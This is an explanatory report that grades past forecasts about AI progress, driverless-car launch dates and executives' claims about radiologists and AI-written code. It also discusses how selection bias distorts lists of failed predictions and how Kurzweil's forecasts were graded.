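The rise from 65 to 75 percent may not mean that AI sped up, because the August grading left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been among the slowest. Lifland and colleagues also graded their own predictions, although they published a spreadsheet of their estimates and admitted to clear failures. Their largest error, which AI Digest's respondents also made, was expecting the public to worry much more about AI. They had also expected that by mid-2026 the Chinese government would consolidate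 the country's AI projects and American laboratories would have security good enough to stop well-resourced criminals, but they found that neither had happened.

Other forecasts of very fast progress have had mixed results. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of its eight main predictions to be on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fade. Some forecasts for 2025 also failed. *2025 in AI predictions* includes one from the commentator Aidan McLau, who gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year, but none did.

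### What AI researchers said to watch for

Forecasts can also predict which developments will come first. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 about whether AI would automate AI research. Seventeen described roughly the same order of events, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then works more independently, and finally makes scientific discoveries. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

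The table lists some of the milestones they suggested. Most came without dates, so they test the expected order better than the timing.

| Milestone | Suggested by | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and coding contests | laboratory researcher | met before the interviews |
| 10,000 lines of code, all correct | professor | probably met for code that is easy to check |
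| Tasks that take a person 40 hours | laboratory researcher | not shown |
| Judging research ideas in an unfamiliar area | company researcher | partly met, on early results |
| Making AI researchers ten times as productive | nonprofit researcher | not met |
| Inventing a new training method that works on a large model | doctoral student | open |

The best evidence on coding is Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering). Its finding covers work whose results are easy to check, which much research code is not. Writing 10,000 lines without a single error is also a demanding standard.

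The researcher who suggested the 40-hour milestone thought that the 50 percent time horizon was doubling every four months and might need five more doublings to reach it, which would take until about spring 2027. That implies a horizon of about an hour and a quarter in 2025 and about five hours by May 2026. That month, METR estimated the horizon of one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. Progress was therefore well ahead of the researcher's rough schedule, but METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, so it may need harder tasks to determine whether AI has reached 40.

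Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study in which AI tools made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR considered this estimate too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as fast. That may well be too high, and it is still far below a tenfold speed-up.

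Lifland and colleagues report preliminary findings from P-Zero Research that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in "research taste", the ability to tell which experiments are worth doing. This is the most surprising result, if it holds up, but the test covered only tasks whose results could be verified. Many of the people interviewed in 2025 expected research taste to come late, so a confirmed result would show that they were partly wrong about the order in which AI would gain abilities.

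### Who is early and who is late?

LEAP's panel forecast an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. For the same date, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, give about three working weeks, or 120 hours, for a central path at the scenario's speed. The actual time horizon was slightly ahead of that path when they graded it in February, but the path required much faster growth during 2026.

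If the horizon keeps doubling every four months from its value on 8 May, it will be about 12 hours at the end of 2026. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for that date would be about seven months too late, since the horizon would have passed 3.4 hours in late May. AI 2027's figure of 120 hours would be about 13 months too early, since the horizon wouldn't reach it until early 2028. Slower growth would make the panel's forecast more accurate and AI 2027's less accurate, but the panel's would be right only if the horizon almost stopped growing.

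Some individual forecasters who follow AI closely also underestimated AI progress in 2026. One, who wrote *Hurtling through 2026*, forecast the 50 percent time horizon in mid-January and by early March thought the forecast was clearly too low. Another, writing for Redwood Research, had expected AI to advance a bit more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but now expects considerably faster progress.

The errors of AI Digest's respondents fall between those of LEAP and AI 2027. Their benchmark forecasts missed in both directions, and their revenue forecast was about five months late, judging by how fast revenue grew that year. The 2016 respondents missed by decades on the Putnam competition, but AI Digest's respondents were forecasting only one year ahead. The AI 2027 scenario covers nearly three years, and its authors' estimates imply that the waits it predicted should have been 1.1 to 1.4 times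 as long. Early results suggest that the LEAP experts, whose main forecasts run to 2030, predicted waits that are too long, by at least four years for FrontierMath.

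## Why did driverless cars miss their promised dates?

Between 2015 and 2020, carmakers and technology companies set dates for driverless cars. Nearly all of them missed their dates, most by years, and some gave up. But the companies were right that driverless cars were coming. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week in cars with nobody at the wheel.

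The table lists some of the best-known promises. A safety driver is an employee who sits at the wheel, ready to take over.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, December 2015 | "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | end of 2017 | Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
| Ford, August 2016 | a "high-volume, fully autonomous" car in a commercial ride service | 2021 | test rides with safety drivers; Ford's partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
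| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | autonomous cars to provide "the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years" | 2021 | people drove nearly all Lyft rides, and Lyft had sold its self-driving division |
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | a Tesla to cross the United States "without the need for a single touch" | end of 2017 | the trip had not taken place |
| General Motors, November 2017 | a large-scale launch of driverless taxis in dense cities | 2019 | its subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
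| Waymo, early 2018 | a driverless taxi service open to the public | 2018 | a service near Phoenix, with safety drivers |
| Elon Musk, April 2019 | "autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Tesla had none |

Rodney Brooks has collected 20 predictions by executives about when driverless cars would arrive. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that 18 were due by the end of 2025 and none of those 18 had come true. The 20 predictions are not a random sample, and his verdict depends partly on a strict definition of driverless, which excludes cars that get remote help from people.

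The companies' predictions about scale were even further off. In March 2018 Waymo announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar electric cars, enough for a million trips a day. It had 1,500 of them in May 2025, according to Brooks, and it now provides half a million rides a week, or about 70,000 a day.

Tesla has kept setting new dates. Musk promised in July 2025 that customers' cars would drive unsupervised in some areas by the end of that year, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026). In October 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, moved the date to the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join Tesla's taxi network and stay within its service areas. In the 10.9 years since Musk's first promise in the table, the date has slipped by about 9.4 years, a slip rate of nearly 0.9, even though Tesla is now promising much less.

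### Driverless taxis in late 2026

| Company | Where the public can ride | Size | Staff in the car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US metropolitan areas | over 4,000 cars | no |
| Zoox | parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco | over 1 million riders so far | no |
| Tesla | seven cities in Texas and Florida, and the San Francisco Bay Area | 811 cars authorised in Texas | only in the Bay Area |
| Cruise | nowhere | closed in December 2024 | – |

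Waymo is far ahead. A CNBC report carried by Formosa Deportiva, *Teslas Cybercab had a rocky first month in Austin* (2026), gives the fleet and ride figures and adds that Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles commercially without a driver. Waymo has also started to beat its own dates. It began 2026 in five cities, with a promise to reach ten by the end of the year, and was in 15 by early October.

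Zoox, which Amazon owns, built its car from scratch without a steering wheel or pedals. It started charging for rides in Las Vegas in August, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox, Alphabet’s Waymo expand robotaxi services to more US cities*. The Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reports that its newest service, in Santa Monica, is so far open only to employees and their friends and families.

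Tesla launched its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat. It gave its first rides without one in January 2026, though Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers* says observers saw another car following behind. On 2 November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where the service runs without safety staff, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). The service is still small, with almost two million unsupervised miles in total, less than 1 percent of Waymo's, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026).

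Tesla has missed its more recent dates by less. Musk said Tesla would reach six more cities by the end of 2025, and it reached none of them in time. But it began unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026 and in Miami in July, as The Standard reports in *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). Those three launches were four to seven months late.

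Cruise once led the field and was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it a year later, even though Cruise had come close to its promised date.

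### What counts as driverless?

Engineers rate self-driving cars by level. A level 4 car needs no human driver within certain limits, such as a mapped part of a city in good weather, and a level 5 car has no such limits. No company claims to have reached level 5.

According to Brooks, a self-driving car originally meant one that people could own and send anywhere they liked. Today the phrase usually means a taxi that works within one service area. The taxis also depend on people outside the car. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups who help Waymo's cars: agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who can tell a car to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who come to shut a door that a passenger left open.

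Brooks thinks a car that relies on remote help falls somewhat short of level 4. The argument for counting it as level 4 is that the remote worker only advises, while the car steers and brakes itself and has to avoid collisions on its own. In 2026 Brooks relaxed his own rule to allow remote help, but he still excludes any service with a safety employee in a front seat.

Whether a promise counts as early or late can depend on the definition used. The pace factor for a single promise is the actual wait divided by the promised wait. Ford made its promise in August 2016 with a deadline of the end of 2021, so the promised wait was 5.4 years. The table shows the pace factor if a promise counts as fulfilled once any company in the United States fulfils it.

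| Meaning of "driverless taxi service" | First reached | Wait from August 2016 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small suburban area, with remote help | October 2020, by Waymo near Phoenix | 4.1 years | 0.8 |
| Part of a major city, with remote help | early 2022, by Cruise in San Francisco | 5.5 years | 1.0 |
| 1,500 cars across several cities, with remote help | about May 2025, by Waymo | 8.7 years | 1.6 |
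| Limited area, without remote help | not by December 2026 | over 10.3 years | over 1.9 |
| Any road in any weather | not by December 2026 | over 10.3 years | over 1.9 |

Ford's date was too late by the loosest definition, but by the strictest, the wait has already been at least 1.9 times as long as Ford predicted and is still growing. The definition in the third row is probably the fairest, because Ford said "high-volume". Ford itself never launched a service, so this ratio can't be calculated for its own cars.

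Musk's 2019 promise does worse, though the definition affects it less. He allowed himself at most 1.7 years. Tesla took 6.2 years to offer rides with an employee in the passenger seat and 6.8 years to offer them without one, so the ratios are 3.6 and 4.0. They are high partly because the promised wait was so short. If Musk had said five years in 2019, the same January 2026 launch would give a ratio below 1.4.

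### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, and prototypes could handle much of it by the mid-2010s. Developers still had to deal with a very large number of situations that are each rare. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists several that Waymo's cars have handled badly in the past year. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 because some had passed school buses that were letting children on or off, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were driving into flooded streets.

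Brooks saw another such case outside his house in San Francisco. A delivery truck was unloading a long pallet on his steep, narrow street, and an empty Waymo tried to squeeze past the overhanging load. He walked toward the car to make it back up, but it tried to pass twice more. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

A fix for one of these problems can also fail. Waymo began driving on California's freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, then returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into another construction zone, though nobody was hurt, and the next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California banned Waymo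 from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them.

Rare driving situations make it hard to predict when cars will be ready to drive themselves, because developers can't count the situations they haven't yet encountered. Engineers who have solved 90% of the problems they know about may have done much less than 90% of the work needed to remove the driver.

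### How reliable is reliable enough?

Driving software that makes frequent mistakes can still be useful if a human driver corrects them. Without a driver, the software has to be several orders of magnitude more reliable.

A car that made a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles would complete 99.6 percent of rides without one if they were 4.25 miles long, the average for Waymo's rides in California. An executive who took a few dozen test rides would very likely see no serious mistakes, and might well conclude that the car was nearly finished. But Waymo's California fleet drove 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026. With that error rate, it would have made about 360 serious mistakes a day.

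Deaths are much rarer still. Human drivers in the United States have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). At the human rate, that chance falls to 5 percent after about 250 million miles. A company would therefore have to drive that far without a death before it could be 95 percent confident that its cars were safer than people by this measure. Waymo's total passed that distance only recently, and no company had nearly that much evidence in 2016.

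Minor collisions provide evidence sooner. Waymo reported 201 in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 6 per million miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable figures. The rate includes any contact, however slight, so it is better evidence that the cars are improving than of how they compare with human drivers.

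### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

Remote help lets a company remove the driver before the software can handle every situation. If a car can detect a situation it can't handle and stop safely, a person in an office can send it instructions. This made driverless taxis possible years earlier, but the service can fail when too many cars need help at once.

That happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut began in the late morning and spread across much of the city by nightfall, and the traffic lights went dark. Drivers there must treat a dark signal as a stop sign in every direction. Waymo designed its cars to do the same, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to go.

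In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic lights that day. But the cars' requests to Waymo's staff spiked, the staff fell behind, and cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion. Waymo told the cars to pull over, paused the service and returned the cars to their depots in waves.

On an ordinary day, cars need help for unrelated reasons, so the requests are spread out and a small team can answer them. During the power cut, the cars all needed help for the same reason, so the requests came together. A team large enough to handle that day would have little to do on most others.

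Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. It responded by telling the cars when there is a power cut, so that they can cross intersections more decisively. Brooks calls the requests a debugging feature that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it expanded. Both accounts suggest that the safeguard worked for a small fleet but failed in a large one, a problem that would have been hard to discover in a pilot project.

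People disagree about how often the cars need help. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people believed it was every few miles. The Californian filings that Hubbard analysed record 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter, about one for every 206 miles or four for every 100 rides. The figures may not be comparable, since a car might get advice without stopping. Even at the lower rate, Waymo's staff helped about 1,760 times a day in California alone.

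### Was regulation to blame?

Regulators have caused some of the delays. Federal safety standards were written for cars with a steering wheel and pedals, so Zoox needed an exemption before it could charge for rides. It received the first such exemption in July 2026, limited to 2,500 cars a year (Popa, 2026, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*). In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla keeps a safety driver in every car because, according to Clubic, it doesn't want to give its data to California's regulator.

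But regulation can't explain most of the missed dates. Texas has relatively lax rules for driverless cars, and Tesla has its headquarters there. If permits had been the main obstacle, Tesla could have launched in Austin years before 2025, and without an employee in each car. Elluswamy said in October 2026 that he expected regulation to become the limiting factor in the first half of 2027, which implies that something else was limiting Tesla until then.

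### The cost of each new city

Companies have had to repeat some of the work of launching driverless cars in each new city, whereas the early promises assumed that once a company had solved self-driving, its cars could go anywhere. Zoox sends ordinary cars with human drivers to map and test a new area before its own vehicles arrive. A taxi company also needs somewhere to charge and clean its cars, and has to teach the local police and fire services how to deal with them. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers by the end of 2025.

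Much of this spending comes before the first fare, and some continues afterwards. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the previous quarter. An average ride of 4.25 miles therefore required about 8.2 miles of driving. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, or been preparing to enter new areas. Empty cars also need remote help, so staff costs rise with total miles driven, including those without a passenger.

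Cost matters more for how fast driverless taxis spread than for when they first appeared. It is relevant to Lyft's promise that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Even if the software had been ready on time, keeping that promise would have required thousands of cars in most American cities.

### Forecasters with nothing to sell

AI researchers, who had no products to launch, expected a longer wait than the companies did. In the 2016 survey, they gave a 50% chance that AI could do a truck driver's job by 2027, six to ten years later than the companies had promised. In January 2018, Brooks didn't expect even a restricted driverless taxi service in a major American city before 2021.

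Automating a truck is a different problem from automating a taxi, because a truck can spend most of its journey on a motorway, where there are few pedestrians and no junctions, but takes much longer to stop. The survey's date was also for when driverless trucks would be feasible, not when they would be deployed. Still, the comparison suggests that the researchers judged the pace of progress more realistically than the executives did.

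Their date could still prove about right. Aurora, the best-known American developer of driverless trucks, has just over 20 of them built or in its fleet, according to the German investor page *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026). FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have launched an autonomous truck service in Texas. Driverless trucks are therefore feasible on some routes, but driving those routes is only part of a truck driver's job.

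It is still unclear whether driverless trucks are cheaper than human drivers, as the survey required. Aurora lost $234 million on revenue of $3 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to RTTNews' *Aurora Innovation, Inc. Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). Much of that loss may well be development costs, which are a poor guide to what each extra truck would cost to run.

Aurora has promised to have 30,000 driverless trucks on the road by 2030. It plans to add 20 a week from December 2026, and a logistics company has signed a non-binding letter of intent for up to 500. At 20 a week, Aurora would have about 4,200 by the end of 2030.

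## Which other dated promises about AI failed, and how representative are they?

Carmakers have made dated promises about AI, and so have scientists and company heads, who have said when it would outperform radiologists, write most software or become smarter than any human. The table lists some of the best-known claims and the latest date each one allows.

| Who and when | Claim | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
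| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher, 2016 | deep learning will "do better than radiologists" within five years, though "it might be ten" | 2026 |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years | April 2026 |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" in 2025 and change what companies produce | end of 2025 |
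| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months | March 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | AI may handle most or all of software engineering in six to twelve months | January 2027 |

Most people understood these claims broadly, and in that sense the ones whose deadlines have passed failed. Altman's came true in a narrower sense, and Amodei's first claim nearly did at his own company, several months late.

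Musk's claim is the hardest to judge because he named no test. By April 2026, AI had won gold at the mathematics olympiad, but there was no general agreement that any system was smarter than the smartest human. Amodei made a similar claim in March 2025 but gave a probability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He was 70 or 80 percent confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do anything a person can do on a computer. At 75 percent, the midpoint, his Brier score will be 0.06 if the forecast comes true by March 2029 and 0.56 if it doesn't.

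### Radiologists

Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his claim at a conference in Toronto. According to MRI Questions, an educational website about medical imaging, he said people should stop training radiologists now because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. He also compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two other leading AI researchers on stage didn't object.

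Radiologists are still in demand ten years later. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 400 of them in 2025, 55 percent more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists in the United States earned $571,000 on average that year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The American College of Radiology expects the supply of radiologists to grow by 26 percent over 30 years, but this is also a forecast, and it comes from the profession's own association.

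These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't directly test his prediction, which is why Gans separates the two. A hospital could employ more radiologists than ever even if software read every scan better than they did. Hinton also didn't say exactly what deep learning would do better.

If he meant particular parts of reading a scan, he was at least partly right. *Radiologists aren’t going anywhere* describes a 40-person AI team in the Mayo Clinic's radiology department, which has licensed or developed more than 250 AI models. AI can measure organs instantly and flag abnormalities. John Halamka, a Mayo Clinic executive, expects that failing to use AI will be malpractice within five years, by about 2030.

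If Hinton meant that AI would do a radiologist's whole job, he was wrong about five years and almost certainly wrong about ten. Radiology Business' *Radiology resident thumbs nose at Nobel Prize winner* quotes a trainee who wrote in 2024 that deep learning "can't do what a radiologist does". The trainee also described a record shortage of radiologists, with scans at some centres backed up for months.

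Following the advice would have made that shortage worse. Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the last trainees would have qualified in about 2021. If a career lasts 30 years, about one radiologist in 30 retires each year, so the country would now have about a sixth fewer radiologists than in 2021.

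### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean everyone's code, and wrote that the change he predicted could eliminate thousands of jobs. But he had said that programmers would still need to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the design was secure. He thought AI would make people more productive while such work remained, but he expected AI to eventually do that work too.

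The table shows how much code AI has written in different places. Merged code is code that a project has accepted into its main version.

| Whose code | When | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US programmers on GitHub | end of 2024 | about 29% |
| Microsoft, some projects | April 2025 | 20–30% |
| Most businesses other than Anthropic | January 2026 | about 20–40% |
| Google, new code | 2026 | 75% |
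| 1,152 open-source projects, merged lines | April to June 2026 | at least 20.6% |
| Anthropic, merged lines | May 2026 | over 80% |

Amodei's prediction clearly failed as a claim about the whole industry. It was due by September 2025, and none of these shares had clearly reached 90 percent even in 2026. Fortune (2026), which gives the range for most businesses, also concluded in January that the prediction had failed.

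*Vibe Coding* (2026) takes its figures for Google and Microsoft from the companies' own chief executives. The open-source figure is independent, but it is a minimum because *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) could count only code that left traces of AI tools, which misses code copied from a chatbot and autocomplete suggestions. The traceable share nearly doubled from 11.1 percent in the previous quarter.

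At Anthropic itself, the prediction looks more late than wrong. Just over seven months after Amodei spoke, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* found that AI wrote about 90 percent of merged lines on a few teams, but that the company average was probably closer to 50 percent. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson put the share at 70 to 90 percent, while Boris Cherny, who runs the company's coding tool, said it was "pretty much 100%" (both figures from Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*).

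The best figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, so Amodei was right to expect a very fast rise. But he had allowed at most six months, and 14 had passed since his prediction. If the share was still below 90 percent, his pace factor is at least 2.3.

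He may have been roughly on time if scripts and experimental code count. Anthropic's leaders estimate that Claude writes 90 percent or more of the company's code by that measure. Redwood Research thought that this share was probably closer to 90 than to 50 percent in autumn 2025, though it is hard to measure. Anthropic also says its own figure for merged code is too low, because it can't trace everything Claude writes and because other software generated some of the remaining lines.

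Amodei himself chose the favourable reading of his prediction. In an interview about seven months after making it, he said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether AI wrote 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, he said it did on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research criticised the "absolutely true" claim more strongly than the missed date, because Amodei never clearly corrected the claim and journalists repeated it.

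The post also tries to measure how wrong Amodei was. It reads "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months and a 65 percent chance of success within six. The writer thinks his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, meaning it would have given slightly more than twice as much probability to what happened.

### Agents in the workforce

Altman's prediction is hard to prove wrong because he said only that OpenAI believed agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* quotes his sentence in full but changes "may" to "will" in its own summary.

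If the claim means that some companies would start giving agents real work, it came true quickly. Anthropic released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The amount of code merged per Anthropic engineer began to climb that year, after four flat years. By 2026, agents at the payments company Stripe were producing more than 1,300 accepted changes a week with no human-written code, according to *Vibe Coding*.

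Much less evidence supports the second half of Altman's claim, that agents would materially change what companies produce. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. *Vibe Coding* also describes data from Faros AI, which tracks 22,000 developers. By May 2026 individual developers were getting more done, but code review time, bugs and failures had all grown several times faster than their output. Altman was right about a few software companies, but his claim remains unproven for companies in general.

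### From a task to a whole occupation

In two cases, people turned a good judgement about one task into a timeline for a whole occupation. Hinton correctly judged that deep learning would become good at reading images, and concluded that hospitals would soon need no new radiologists. Amodei was right that AI would write much more code, and some of his listeners concluded that programmers would soon lose their jobs. He later said people thought his prediction had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers.

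The difference between the two can be large. Suppose a programmer spends half their time writing code and the rest on planning, reviewing and meetings. If AI writes 90 percent of the code and this takes none of the programmer's time, 55 percent of the old work remains, so the programmer can do at most 1.8 times as much as before. Even if AI wrote all the code, the limit would be 2. The steps that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole process, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

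In practice the gain can be much smaller, because AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, 2025) produced the 29 percent estimate for American programmers. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), the same study found that adopting AI was associated with an increase of only 3.6 percent in the code people contributed each quarter.

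Amodei's January 2026 claim does concern the whole occupation, since it covers software engineering from start to finish. It isn't due until January 2027, but Anthropic's evidence from May suggests much remained to be done. Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks staff gave it, up from 26 percent six months earlier, but it was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. Human review had also become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

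### Why famous failures give no failure rate

These claims are well known partly because they failed. Few people remember who correctly predicted in 2016 that hospitals would still need radiologists in 2026. A list of failures can show that experts sometimes make a particular mistake, but not how often, because it leaves out the claims that came true.

Even a list that includes some successes will make failure look too common if failures are easier to remember. Let *f* be the share of all claims that fail, and suppose people are *k* times as likely to remember a failure as a success. Failures then make up *kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*) of the claims they remember. If *k* is 10 and half of all claims fail, failures make up 91 percent of the remembered claims. If only a fifth fail, they still make up 71 percent. Nobody has measured *k*, so we can't calculate the real failure rate from a list of famous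 claims.

The person who compiles a list of failed predictions also chooses how each one is worded and tested, and has a reason to choose wording and tests that make it look bad. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous archive of such predictions, gives Hinton's a due date of 2021 and omits his remark that it might take ten years. It then counts him as wrong because the number of radiologists has grown, although the words it quotes are about whether AI would do better than radiologists.

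The marking rules can favour one side too. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*, another anonymous site, marks a prediction wrong if its deadline passes without the event. But it doesn't penalise people for predicting that something would not happen when it did, unless they were clearly wrong about the direction. A forecaster therefore loses credit for being five years too optimistic but may lose none for being five years too cautious.

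People who make a living from predictions have the opposite incentive. The writer Dan Luu graded futurists and found that those with poor records often used a few successes to sell their next predictions. To avoid choosing people whose record he already knew, he took his main group from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. All of them did badly. The three he could give a percentage scored 3, 7 and 10 percent, and many of the others' predictions were too vague or too far in the future to judge.

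For comparison, Luu also picked several people from memory as accurate predictors, two of whom scored 50 and 100 percent. He acknowledges that choosing them this way may well introduce bias. Long-range prediction would seem fairly easy from this second group alone and nearly impossible from the first.

Famous cases are still useful for studying how predictions go wrong, because that doesn't require the typical sample needed to estimate a failure rate. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) analysed five of them to develop better ways of judging such claims.

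### Drawing a fair sample

A fair sample would include every dated claim that a fixed group of people made in a fixed period. For example, a researcher could take everyone who ran one of the 20 best-funded AI companies at the start of 2018, and collect every dated claim they made in interviews, earnings calls and posts over the next five years. The researcher should choose people by their position in 2018 rather than today, because some who were badly wrong may have since lost their companies, and those who now run the largest ones may owe their position to a successful bet on fast progress.

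The researcher would then copy each claim in full, including words such as "may" and "probably", and write down what would count as success before looking up the result. As with AI milestones, people who had no part in choosing the claims should grade each one under both a strict and a generous reading. Claims that aren't due yet would stay in the sample as unresolved.

If such a study graded 100 unrelated claims and half of them failed, the true failure rate would probably be between 40 and 60 percent, which would be precise enough to be useful. But many claims about AI depend on the same developments, which would make the range wider.

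The main obstacle is the work involved. Arb Research, a consultancy, needed about eight person-weeks to collect and grade predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tested whether a language model could do part of this work. In a newspaper article by Asimov, the model found 10 of the 14 predictions that human readers had found, and it gave 7 of those 10 the same score as the human readers did.

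This is encouraging, but it comes from one article with fairly explicit predictions. Spicer's model combined some predictions that the human readers had counted separately, which changes the denominator. It also didn't search for sources, which took five of Arb's eight weeks.

### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, is the best-documented case of a forecaster whose predictions other people have graded as a whole. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he made long lists of predictions about technology in 2009 and 2019. Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who had studied famous AI predictions, organised volunteers to rate each prediction in both lists on a five-point scale from true to false.

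| Who graded | Which predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 predictions | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | predictions for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 predictions for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | a list on Wikipedia | 7% | – |

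*Assessing Kurzweil* gives the figures for 2009 and Kurzweil's own counts, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the figures for 2019. The volunteers' percentages are shares of all their judgements, because many predictions had several graders. For 2019 they made 3,078 judgements, and more than half were simply "false".

Armstrong's gradings meet most of the conditions for a fair sample, because they cover Kurzweil's whole list rather than his most famous hits or misses, and Kurzweil didn't grade himself. But they cover only one person, who is known for bold predictions, and they don't measure how often the heads of AI companies are wrong about the next year or two.

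They also show how much a score depends on the grader. Two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points on the predictions for 2009, and Kurzweil gave himself a score at least twice as high as either group did. Part of the difference may come from how graders divide the text into predictions. One volunteer pointed out that Kurzweil had predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel and had added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. That is a score of 50 percent if the parts count as two predictions, but a failure if they count as one.

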